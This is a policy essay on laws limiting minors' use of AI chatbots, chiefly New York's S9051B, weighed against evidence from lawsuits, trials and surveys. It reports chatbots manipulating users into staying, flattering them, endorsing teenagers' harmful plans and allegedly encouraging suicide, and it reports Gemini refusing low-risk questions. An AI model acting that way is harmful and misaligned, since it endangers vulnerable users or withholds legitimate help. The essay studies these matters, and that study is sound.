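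This rule doesn't require anyone to prove their age, and an 85-year-old can keep using a chatbot. But the regulator has to prove a great deal, often after the damage is done. The rule also lists the vulnerabilities it covers, which can leave out people who need protection. A lonely 45-year-old widower is easy to exploit, for example, but it is unclear whether widowhood counts as a "specific social situation."

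### What New York's law covers

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (WSHU, 2025). Operators must also remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, keeps those duties and adds rules about how a chatbot may behave.

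The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) applies to any "covered AI companion," which includes every generative AI system that people interact with in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs." This definition covers ChatGPT as well as artificial boyfriends. The breadth may be a precaution, because companies could easily escape a law limited to products marketed as companions. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were trying to get state rules written to exempt some of their key products.

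The law lists 12 "unsafe" features. A chatbot has one if, at any point in an interaction, it does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals, whether or not the user asked;
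4. engages in flattery or sycophancy;
5. raises the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
6. uses health or personal information that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings;
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
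9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourages users to keep their conversations secret, isolate themselves or avoid seeking help;
11. puts keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety guardrails;
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material.

A company may provide these features to someone in New York only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the person is not a minor, and doesn't actually know otherwise. Until an adult passes the check, the company has to treat her as a minor.

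The Business Council of New York State, which represents employers, objected to this arrangement in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill. The council thought the bill set conflicting standards, because it defines a covered minor as someone the company knows to be a minor but also requires the company to check everyone's age. The two standards can work together, though. If a 17-year-old fools a proper age check, the company has probably not broken the law, but it has to turn the features off once it learns her real age. It is less clear whether a company "knows" what a user has told only its chatbot.

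The exemptions are narrow. They cover customer service, tools for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and systems that a business uses internally. A customer service or research tool qualifies only if it can't respond on other topics, so a general chatbot doesn't qualify. A tutor that can discuss only chemistry might qualify as research assistance, but the law doesn't mention education.

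Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to repay its profits or destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would also have let injured users sue and stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me" with minors. Legislators dropped both provisions but made the rule on flattery stricter. It now prohibits all flattery, not just flattery that takes priority over the user's safety.

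### Whether New York's law shuts minors out

Hochul described the law as a limit on chatbots' behavior. In a statement quoted in Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026), she objected to chatbots that encourage self-harm or are "pretending to be their friend or more." The text does not stop a 14-year-old from asking about photosynthesis. Yet the committee chaired by the bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, announced its progress under the headline *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (New York State Senate, 2026). The Business Council also complained that the bill would "effectively ban minors."

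For companion chatbots, the headline is about right. A character that can't seem alive, be anyone's friend or bring up what the user confided yesterday is no longer really a companion. The law's supporters want these restrictions to eliminate the product.

A general assistant can do most of its work without the 12 features, but removing them also prevents some useful things. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln for a history class to interview seems to violate the first item, since it would be suggesting that it is a human character. If a 16-year-old mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks for a cookie recipe on Wednesday, the chatbot is not allowed to use the allergy information, because it is health information more than 12 hours old. This makes the answer more dangerous. The same item would stop a chatbot from taking into account that a user talked about suicide the night before,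 unless the user brings it up again.

Legislators presumably wanted to prevent chatbots from using private things users had told them earlier to deepen the users' attachment. An exception for using health information to keep users safe would have preserved most of that protection.

Other items are vague rather than harmful. If a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "the second is clearer because it names the subject" is probably allowed, but "I love the second one" probably isn't. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the law leaves it uncertain "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

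Vagueness matters more when the penalties are high, because language models don't behave identically every time. Suppose a company has 100,000 teenage users in New York who each have ten conversations a week. If its chatbot flatters users in one conversation out of 10,000, that makes 100 violations a week and a maximum penalty of $2.5 million. The attorney general is unlikely to seek the maximum for an occasional compliment, and may not treat each conversation as a separate violation. But a company that earns little from teenagers could reasonably decide to turn them away, and a law that restricts only a feature would then have shut them out of the whole product.

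So the law bars teenagers from companion chatbots but only limits the features they can use in general assistants. They keep access to general assistants only as long as companies find it worthwhile to offer a version teenagers can use, which the law doesn't require.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or putting agreement with the child ahead of the truth. Hardly any company could promise that its chatbot met this standard. Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but feared it would unintentionally lead to a "total ban on the use of these products by minors," and argued that young people need to learn to use AI safely. On the same day, he signed a milder law on disclosures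 and suicide prevention.

New York's law doesn't require a company to show that its chatbot is incapable of bad behavior, the requirement that caused much of the trouble in California. But it covers far more products. California's AB 1064 applied to chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship, for example by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. New York's law prohibits several of those traits in nearly every chatbot. If Newsom's worry about AB 1064 was justified, it also applies to New York's law, which covers homework helpers as well as companion chatbots.

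In September 2026, ABC News reported, Newsom signed a law under which chatbot developers in California must evaluate how a model could harm children, document what they did to remove those dangers and undergo an outside audit. Unlike New York's law, it gives companies a reason to find out what their products do to children.

### What supporters and opponents want

Supporters of the New York law think these features are the danger and that children lose little without them. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on media and technology, said that offering such features to children is "reckless endangerment of our children." Melinda Person, president of the state teachers' union, said children deserve the chance to build real human connections without technology getting in the way. Explaining the earlier law in 2025, Hochul argued that young people who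 turn to AI for friendship risk poor social development, and that companies store what users say to keep them engaged.

The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, added a political argument for the bill, praising it as written by lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates, "not by the industry it regulates." That is a fair point, given what companies were seeking in other states. More than 20 organizations and 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed the bill. Steyer called it the country's strongest AI safety bill for children, but his organization, Common Sense Media, had helped write it.

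The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a trade group for technology firms, objected that the bill would eliminate adaptive tutors and special education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate students. It also warned that minors might move to foreign or underground companion services, which is the access argument about people who use a product despite being excluded from it. How many would do so is an empirical question, and a trade group has an incentive to assume the number is high. CCIA complained, too, that New York was adding a second law before anyone could measure the effect of the first, which had been in force for only seven months.

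CCIA wanted the law to apply only to children under 13, the age in the federal law on children's online privacy. That would leave out nearly all the teenagers whose attachment to companion chatbots prompted the law. Different rules for different ages would still make sense, because a 16-year-old uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old.

Ambrose makes a broader case against this kind of law. She writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors innovation and light regulation and gets some of its money from technology companies. She accepts that child suicides and other recent tragedies show a clear need for regulation, but she thinks legislators are reusing methods that failed with social media. She opposes age checks for all users, bans on chatbots for all minors and rules that "scapegoat sycophancy." She prefers better parental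 controls, standards for conversations about suicide, narrower definitions and more money for research.

Her objection to bans is stronger than her objection to rules about sycophancy, since a chatbot that stops flattering children can still teach them.

### The bills in Congress

Federal law could replace this patchwork, but Congress has not agreed on what it should contain. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions. As introduced, it would also require every chatbot company to verify the ages of all its users, and would punish companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

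The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would instead let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and turn off rewards and push notifications. Ambrose calls the bill flawed but approves of giving parents this control, since families differ in what they want and what their children need.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends free expression and privacy online, takes the opposite view of the same bill. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, accepts that Congress should examine how minors use AI, but calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for how teenagers get access to AI.

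The disagreement is partly about whether parental controls are voluntary. Optional controls let one family allow two hours a day and another allow none. A statute that makes parental management a condition of access requires a family that trusts its 17-year-old to manage her anyway. It also gives parents power over teenagers who may have good reason to want privacy, such as a boy who wants to ask whether what his father does to him is abuse. ITIF and EFF both oppose heavy-handed rules, but ITIF mostly wants to leave decisions to parents and companies, while EFF is also concerned about teenagers themselves.

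Two more Senate proposals followed in the summer. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which would impose federal duties on safety, privacy and parental control. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a bill that would require parental safeguards and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic exchanges with children. Both bills are closer to restricting features than to the GUARD Act's age gate.

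None of these bills appears to have become law by mid-November 2026. In June the House passed its own children's online safety package by a large majority, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four rival proposals, some about chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators considered the House package "toothless."

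Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that by November, senators were hoping to attach child-safety measures to the annual defense bill. The measure already in the Senate's draft would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms, but it would not limit anyone's access to a chatbot. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and eight states have sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults.

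### How adults pay for age checks

Any rule that treats minors differently requires age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age. A company can ask for a photo of a driver's license, check a bank card, or estimate age from a selfie or account activity. Asking users to tick a box confirming they are old enough is cheaper, but children can lie. New York accepts a user's own statement of age only when the user claims to be a minor.

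These checks fall mostly on adults, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone else. Adults in New York who want a chatbot that gives opinions or remembers a health problem will have to prove their age or use the version for children. Those who prove their age also have to trust whoever handles the proof. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from an outside contractor. Many of those users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. New York requires companies to delete such information immediately after the check and use it for nothing else, which should reduce the risk if companies comply.

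Most people can pass an age check with a selfie instead of a document, but software that estimates age from a face is typically off by a few years. A company that wants to keep out 17-year-olds therefore has to ask for more proof from anyone who looks younger than, say, 25. An 80-year-old without a driver's license will pass easily, but a 19-year-old without one may fail, as may someone whose face the software misreads because of a disability or an injury.

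Millions of American adults have no current government photo ID, and many immigrants who have one are afraid to show it. New York's law helps these people less than it seems to. Yanes reports that companies must offer at least one option that does not "depend solely on a government ID." But under the bill's interim rules, which apply until the attorney general's rules are ready, that option must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the chatbot company. A company could apparently comply by using an outside firm that inspects everyone's ID and passes on only the word "adult." This would protect privacy but would not help people who have no ID. The attorney general could fix this by requiring at least one method that needs no document.

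Ambrose proposes a "child flag" that would avoid most of these drawbacks. A parent setting up a phone or tablet would mark it as a child's, and the device would then signal this to apps and websites, which would have to block age-restricted content. Adults would not have to prove their age, and no chatbot company would collect anyone's ID. But the flag is optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never turn it on, and some of those children are among the least supervised in general.

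New York's law treats a person of unknown age as a child, while the child flag treats them as an adult. Legislators could avoid this choice for some of the 12 features by banning them for everyone, which would require no age check. A chatbot that urges its user toward suicide, for example, is dangerous at any age, but New York's law forbids it only for minors and for people who haven't yet proved that they are adults.

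## What chatbots do for and to the groups they are kept from

A legislator deciding whether to keep 15-year-olds away from chatbots needs to know how many teenagers chatbots harm, how many they help, and what teenagers do when a service shuts them out. Nobody has measured the harm well enough to give a rate, and hardly anyone has followed teenagers after a service closed to them. The evidence on benefits is better and includes randomized trials, but outside tutoring these mostly enrolled adults, and the mental health trials excluded people in the worst condition.

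### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The best-known evidence of harm comes from court papers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had been struggling with his mental health and, Fortune (2026) reported, had sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court then dismissed her case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen it. The filings contain no admission of liability, and the companies did not disclose the terms. Because the case settled, no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death, and the public will not see the company records that a trial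 might have revealed.

OpenAI faces more cases than Character.AI did, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 of them. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the plaintiffs' allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died in the five wrongful-death claims that the plaintiffs' lawyers described. Adam Raine was 16 and Amaurie Lacey was 17. The others were 23, 26 and 48, so no age limit would have protected them. OpenAI denies causing Raine's death and has said that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

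A lawsuit from October 2026 makes the best case for an age limit, if its allegations are true. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped bring it, describes Mathias Habib as a healthy 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. A check for known mental illness would therefore have missed him. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations over three months and convinced him that life was suffering. His father accepts that AI will help cure cancer, but asks what purpose letting it talk to children serves.

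Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states' main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents. To win on that charge, a state mainly has to prove that OpenAI misled people, so it could win without showing that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

Even a long list of deaths could not show how dangerous chatbots are. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about two-thirds of American teenagers use them, so if chatbots had no effect on anyone, about two-thirds of the teenagers who die by suicide would still have used one. Lawsuits also leave out the cases in which a chatbot persuades a teenager to call a crisis line. Transcripts can still show that a product behaved in a way no company should allow, which is a good reason to fix it, but a legislator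 can't learn from them whether teenagers as a group would be safer without it.

### Company figures and test conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant roughly 1.2 million people. Another 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

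Both supporters and opponents of bans can cite the 1.2 million figure. It counts people who told ChatGPT about their distress, many of whom were presumably suicidal before they opened the app. OpenAI did not say how many were minors. At this scale, the quality of a chatbot's replies to suicidal people matters a great deal. Barring them from chatbots removes the chance of a good reply as well as the danger of a bad one.

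Researchers have tested those replies by pretending to be people in trouble. In 2025 the psychiatrist Andrew Clark invented several distressed teenagers and put their harmful plans to ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. The chatbots endorsed the plan in 19 of 60 cases, and none of them opposed every plan. Nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, and three supported a 14-year-old boy's wish to date his 24-year-old teacher.

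General assistants seem to do better, though they can be too cautious. Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk, repeating each question 100 times with each chatbot. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the highest-risk questions and always answered the lowest-risk ones. For questions in between, whether they answered did not correspond to the clinicians' grades. Gemini often declined even low-risk questions, including requests for statistics.

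Companies have since replaced all of these models. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Tests like these are good at finding faults, and companies can run them before releasing a product. But they do not measure what happens to a real teenager, who may ignore the bad advice or come back to the chatbot every night for a year.

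### Companion use over weeks and months

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The assigned features, such as a voice or a personal topic, made only small differences. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study could not show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

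In a British trial with more than 3,500 adults, Hannah Rose Kirk and her colleagues tested the worry about companions more directly by varying how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks went by, yet showed growing signs of attachment to them. A month of regular use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. This is some of the best evidence against companion chatbots, because the researchers controlled the feature that critics object to.

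Companies can also design a companion to be hard to leave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analyzed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps. In 37.4 percent of cases, the chatbot responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased users' engagement after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

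Neither the MIT trial nor the British one enrolled anyone under 18. Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from what they write to each other online.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The writers said they used AI companions for comfort, to try out an identity and to rehearse difficult conversations. They also described dependence, withdrawal from friends and trouble at school. Many knew that the companion was a machine but still felt guilt or grief over it, including when the company changed the model or the service went down. This suggests that reminding users every few hours that they are talking to software, as New York requires, will not do much about attachment, and that closing a service abruptly can hurt the users who depend on it most.

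These posts can't show how common any of this is. The researchers started with 895,600 posts and kept only those with words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, so they were bound to find a lot of all three. They used a language model to estimate whether each writer was between 13 and 17 from clues such as mentions of homework, and did not check anyone's age.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), which did not set out to find problems, gives a more positive picture. It examined what 4,172 users, half of them aged 13 to 17, wrote in Character.AI's official Discord community. Most of the users (59 percent) made their own characters. Some used characters to calm down or work out who they were, and others used them for stories, jokes and games. The researchers argue that adults misread much of this play as distress. But the sample has the opposite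 bias to studies that look for problems, because enthusiasts join a product's official fan community and teenagers harmed by the product probably leave it.

### Therabot and the people who could not join the trial

The most important trial of benefits tested Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for mental health treatment and trained on dialogues written for the purpose. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted people to use it every day for four weeks, and they could use it if they liked for four more.

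The table gives the average change in symptoms, in points. Each condition has its own scale, so the points can't be compared across rows. The effect size is the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread in scores. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

| Condition | Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list, 4 weeks | Therabot, 8 weeks | Waiting list, 8 weeks | Effect size |
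|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.1 | −2.6 | −7.9 | −4.2 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Generalized anxiety | −2.3 | −0.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 | 0.79–0.84 |
| High risk of an eating disorder | −9.8 | −1.7 | −10.2 | −3.7 | 0.63–0.82 |

The average participant used Therabot for about six hours in total. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), participants said they could trust it about as much as a professional and communicate with it about as well.

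A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it get no treatment and know it. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether Therabot is as good as a therapist. But many people have no therapist because they live too far from one or can't pay, and for them the waiting list is a fair comparison.

Other trials found smaller effects in the same direction. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reviews 14 studies of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioral therapy techniques. Depression fell in the short term across the studies, but results for anxiety were mixed. In the earliest randomized trial, college students who used a chatbot called Woebot for two weeks improved more than students who only got information to read, with an effect size for depression of about 0.44.

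The Therabot trial largely left out the people lawmakers most want to protect. Its registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, excluded anyone under 18 and anyone in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that participants in the eating disorder group were at risk but did not yet have an established disorder. A separate pilot study of a chatbot for people with established eating disorders enrolled 26 adults and had no comparison group.

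The exclusions were reasonable for a first trial, since it would be hard to justify leaving a suicidal person on a waiting list for eight weeks. Even with these exclusions, staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies from the chatbot, such as medical advice. The results are therefore for a chatbot supervised by staff, and the trial did not test the unsupervised version that a company might sell.

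Some later studies are stricter. A trial listed by Syfrah tests a chatbot such as ChatGPT as an addition to ordinary therapy, so every participant already has a therapist. It still excludes anyone who has ever been hospitalized for suicidality or diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, however long ago. The excluded people use ChatGPT on their own. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. Whether or not he is right, a trial that excludes everyone with his diagnosis cannot measure how often this happens to them.

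Small, short trials can also miss rare harms. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* compared a version of Woebot that used generative AI with one that used only scripted rules, in 160 adults over two weeks. No serious adverse events occurred. But the generative group had only 81 people, so the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 4 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

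Researchers could include people at high risk without leaving anyone untreated if everyone got ordinary care, half also got the chatbot, and clinicians monitored the conversations. Trials can also include older teenagers. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) accepted people from the age of 16 who were waiting for eating disorder treatment. Its chatbot followed fixed rules, which presumably made it easier to admit minors. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with plain ChatGPT, which the Therabot trial had not done, but its 185 participants were all adults.

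### Schoolwork

Tutoring trials provide the best evidence on the question Mathias Habib's father asked, because their participants were minors. The trials show benefits, but only when the chatbot or the lesson was designed to help students learn.

In 2023 Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent and the tutor version by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, because many had asked it for the answers. Students who had used the tutor version did about as well as those who had practiced without AI.

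Giving students the answer caused most of the harm, and removing that one feature was enough to prevent it. That favors restricting features over barring students. It also shows that leaving students alone with a general chatbot can make them learn less, even when it never flatters them or pretends to be a friend.

More recent trials have found gains after students stop using the chatbot, or on problems they had not seen before. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, secondary students used a chatbot with a teacher's guidance after school, twice a week for six weeks. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test than students who had not attended the sessions. Part of this gain must come from the extra hours of teaching, which the other students did not get. In British schools, Google and the tutoring company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Human tutors read each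 message before it went out and sent about three-quarters with almost no changes. Students with this help solved 66.2 percent of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only human tutors.

These trials had adults in the room or on the line and measured test scores, so they don't show what the same chatbot does for a 14-year-old alone at midnight. But they do show that researchers can enroll hundreds of minors in randomized studies of chatbots, with safeguards and parents' agreement.

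### Disabled people and older adults

For disabled people the benefits can be obvious without a trial. A blind woman can photograph a letter or her oven dial and ask a chatbot what it shows, where she once had to find a sighted person. But she can't easily tell whether the answer is right. Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and his colleagues had 20 blind and low-vision people keep a diary of their use of such an app for two weeks. On the whole they were satisfied with it and found it fairly trustworthy, although it got about 22 percent of their follow-up questions wrong. The study was too small to show how often such mistakes lead to injuries, for example when the app misreads a medicine label.

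If a law to protect minors imposed a general age gate, blind teenagers would lose access to chatbots that describe photos as well as to AI girlfriends. A company could easily keep photo descriptions available to all ages. Someone would still have to test whether the app works as well for a blind 12-year-old as for an adult, since their questions and surroundings differ.

The evidence on companions for older adults is weaker than the enthusiasm for them. New York's Office for the Aging gave a talking tabletop companion called ElliQ to several hundred older people, and announced that 95 percent of users said it reduced their loneliness. There was no comparison group, and people who disliked the device had probably stopped using it. Xu and colleagues argue that restrictions would take away something valuable, citing a survey of about a thousand students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty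 of them said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Those reports deserve to be taken seriously, but like the lawsuits, each relies on one person's account of what would have happened without the chatbot.

People with dementia, who could be the easiest to mislead, are mostly absent from the research. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combines trials of chatbots for depression and leaves out studies of dementia, autism, bipolar disorder and psychosis. Those exclusions make sense in a review about depression, but a legislator looking for evidence on therapy chatbots would find little about any of these groups.

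### Where teenagers go when a service closes to them

The only direct measure of how many people use a major chatbot despite being barred from it comes from the Pew survey, whose figures for each product Scientific American charted. In the fall of 2025, 3 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17, or around 600,000 teenagers, said they used Claude, which bars everyone under 18. ChatGPT, which accepts teenagers, was used by 59 percent. This difference does not prove that Claude's age limit works, because Claude was also much less popular with adults.

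In the same Pew survey, taken a few weeks before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, 9 percent of teenagers said they used it. A repeat survey would show how many got around the rule, but not how many moved to other companions. Robb, presenting a Common Sense Media survey of teenagers, called Character.AI the most popular companion platform among them, yet 72 percent of those surveyed had tried an AI companion. Some of the gap between 9 and 72 percent exists because Common Sense Media asked about any past use, but many teenagers must have used something else as a companion, quite possibly ChatGPT. Closing the best-known companion service to minors therefore affects only part of the behavior that worries people.

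Some of the teenagers went to small companion sites, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and developers of these sites went there to recruit them. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and put the age of his core users at "16 to 25, give or take." Many such sites only ask users to tick a box to prove their age. Reporters found characters built around incest and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner." A site called Seewa AI promised users that their conversations were encrypted, but its developer could read every one.

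The restriction left a teenager who made this move less safe than before, an example of pathogenic vulnerability. No published study has counted how many teenagers moved to a worse site, moved to a better one or gave up companions altogether. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users. A larger site, OpenCharacter, claimed 100,000, half a percent of Character.AI's 20 million, but its founder collected no data on age. He recruited early users from Character.AI's online communities, but they may have left because of its content filters rather than its age limit. Xu and colleagues are confident that restriction moves users elsewhere and can increase the total harm, but they give no figures.

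Social media offers a rough comparison. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) reports interviews with children about a new ban on social media accounts for their age group. Some had received repeated warnings to verify their age. One said TikTok had their real age and nothing had happened. Others noticed they could still watch TikTok and YouTube without an account. A ban enforced this loosely does little to protect children. Chatbots may differ, since a companion that remembers its user is less useful without an account.

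Bans also make it harder to study how chatbots affect the people who are banned. Before Character.AI barred minors from its chatbots in November 2025, researchers could study how they used them by reading their posts in a public forum. Now a 15-year-old who still uses the chatbots has to lie about her age, which gives her a reason not to discuss it, and a university's review board may hesitate to let researchers recruit her. Blake and a colleague similarly complained in *How do teens really use AI companions* (The Week, 2026) that the ban had also silenced the creative experiments. A laboratory can still build its own companion and test it with teenagers whose parents agree, but that will not show how teenagers behave with the commercial ones.

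A ban can also produce good evidence if someone collects it. Character.AI cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds on a known date. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so comparing their sleep, moods and friendships over the following months would have come close to a randomized trial of taking a companion away. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Outside researchers didn't know who had lost access, though the company did. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) includes a warning that a lack of public data delayed action on social media, and a call for laws that make companies share more of what they know. A state that orders a service to shut out minors could use the same law to make it help researchers follow those who lose access.

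## Where the comparison between drug trials and AI holds and where it fails

The history of drug trials suggests an argument against keeping teenagers, patients or other groups away from AI:

1. When researchers left groups out of drug trials, those groups took the drugs anyway, without evidence about dose or safety.
2. Rules that keep groups away from AI products resemble those exclusions.
3. So the rules will leave these groups using AI that nobody has tested on them.

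There is good evidence for the first step. The second is harder to judge because almost any two policies are alike in some way, and the likeness matters only if it involves what caused the harm in medicine. That harm had three causes: the excluded groups got the drugs anyway, companies had reasons not to study those groups, and doctors assumed that results from other people would apply to them.

### What AI restrictions share with the old exclusions

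Drugs still reached groups that were excluded only from trials. Women could buy aspirin throughout the years when researchers were testing it on men. An AI restriction usually applies to the product, so a 15-year-old who wants to use Claude has to lie about her age. Few teenagers use Claude, but closing one product does little if another is easy to find. A rule at a single company leaves many teenagers in much the same position as the women who bought aspirin. If the state could enforce a law that closed every chatbot to teenagers, many might give up trying to use one.

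The second resemblance is closer. A drug company that had tested a product only in adults could warn against giving it to children and leave the doctor to take the blame. Terms of service that bar minors can work similarly. If a teenager comes to harm, the company can point out that she broke the rules. A study of its teenage users would prove it knew about them. Makers of AI medical devices can leave age off the label.

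As for the third, Johnson and Fee observed that without data on women, doctors would go on applying results from men to them, which reduced neither the risk to women nor the cost to society. People now extrapolate from adults to minors, both to defend chatbots and to restrict them. For example, a company relies on trials in adults to reassure parents, or a legislator cites findings about lonely adults as a reason to restrict 15-year-olds' use.

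### Opening a product is different from running a trial

One problem with the argument is that "inclusion" changes meaning. In medicine, it meant letting women and children into studies, but with AI, people often take it to mean letting them use the product.

Lifting an age limit on an AI product is very different from running a trial. In one trial, MIT and OpenAI assigned adults to different versions of ChatGPT. According to *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a review board approved the study, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants explicitly consented to the analysis of their conversations and received $100 for finishing. OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the data to MIT. A company that lifts its age limit does none of this, so it can expose millions of teenagers to a product and learn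 very little about how it affects them.

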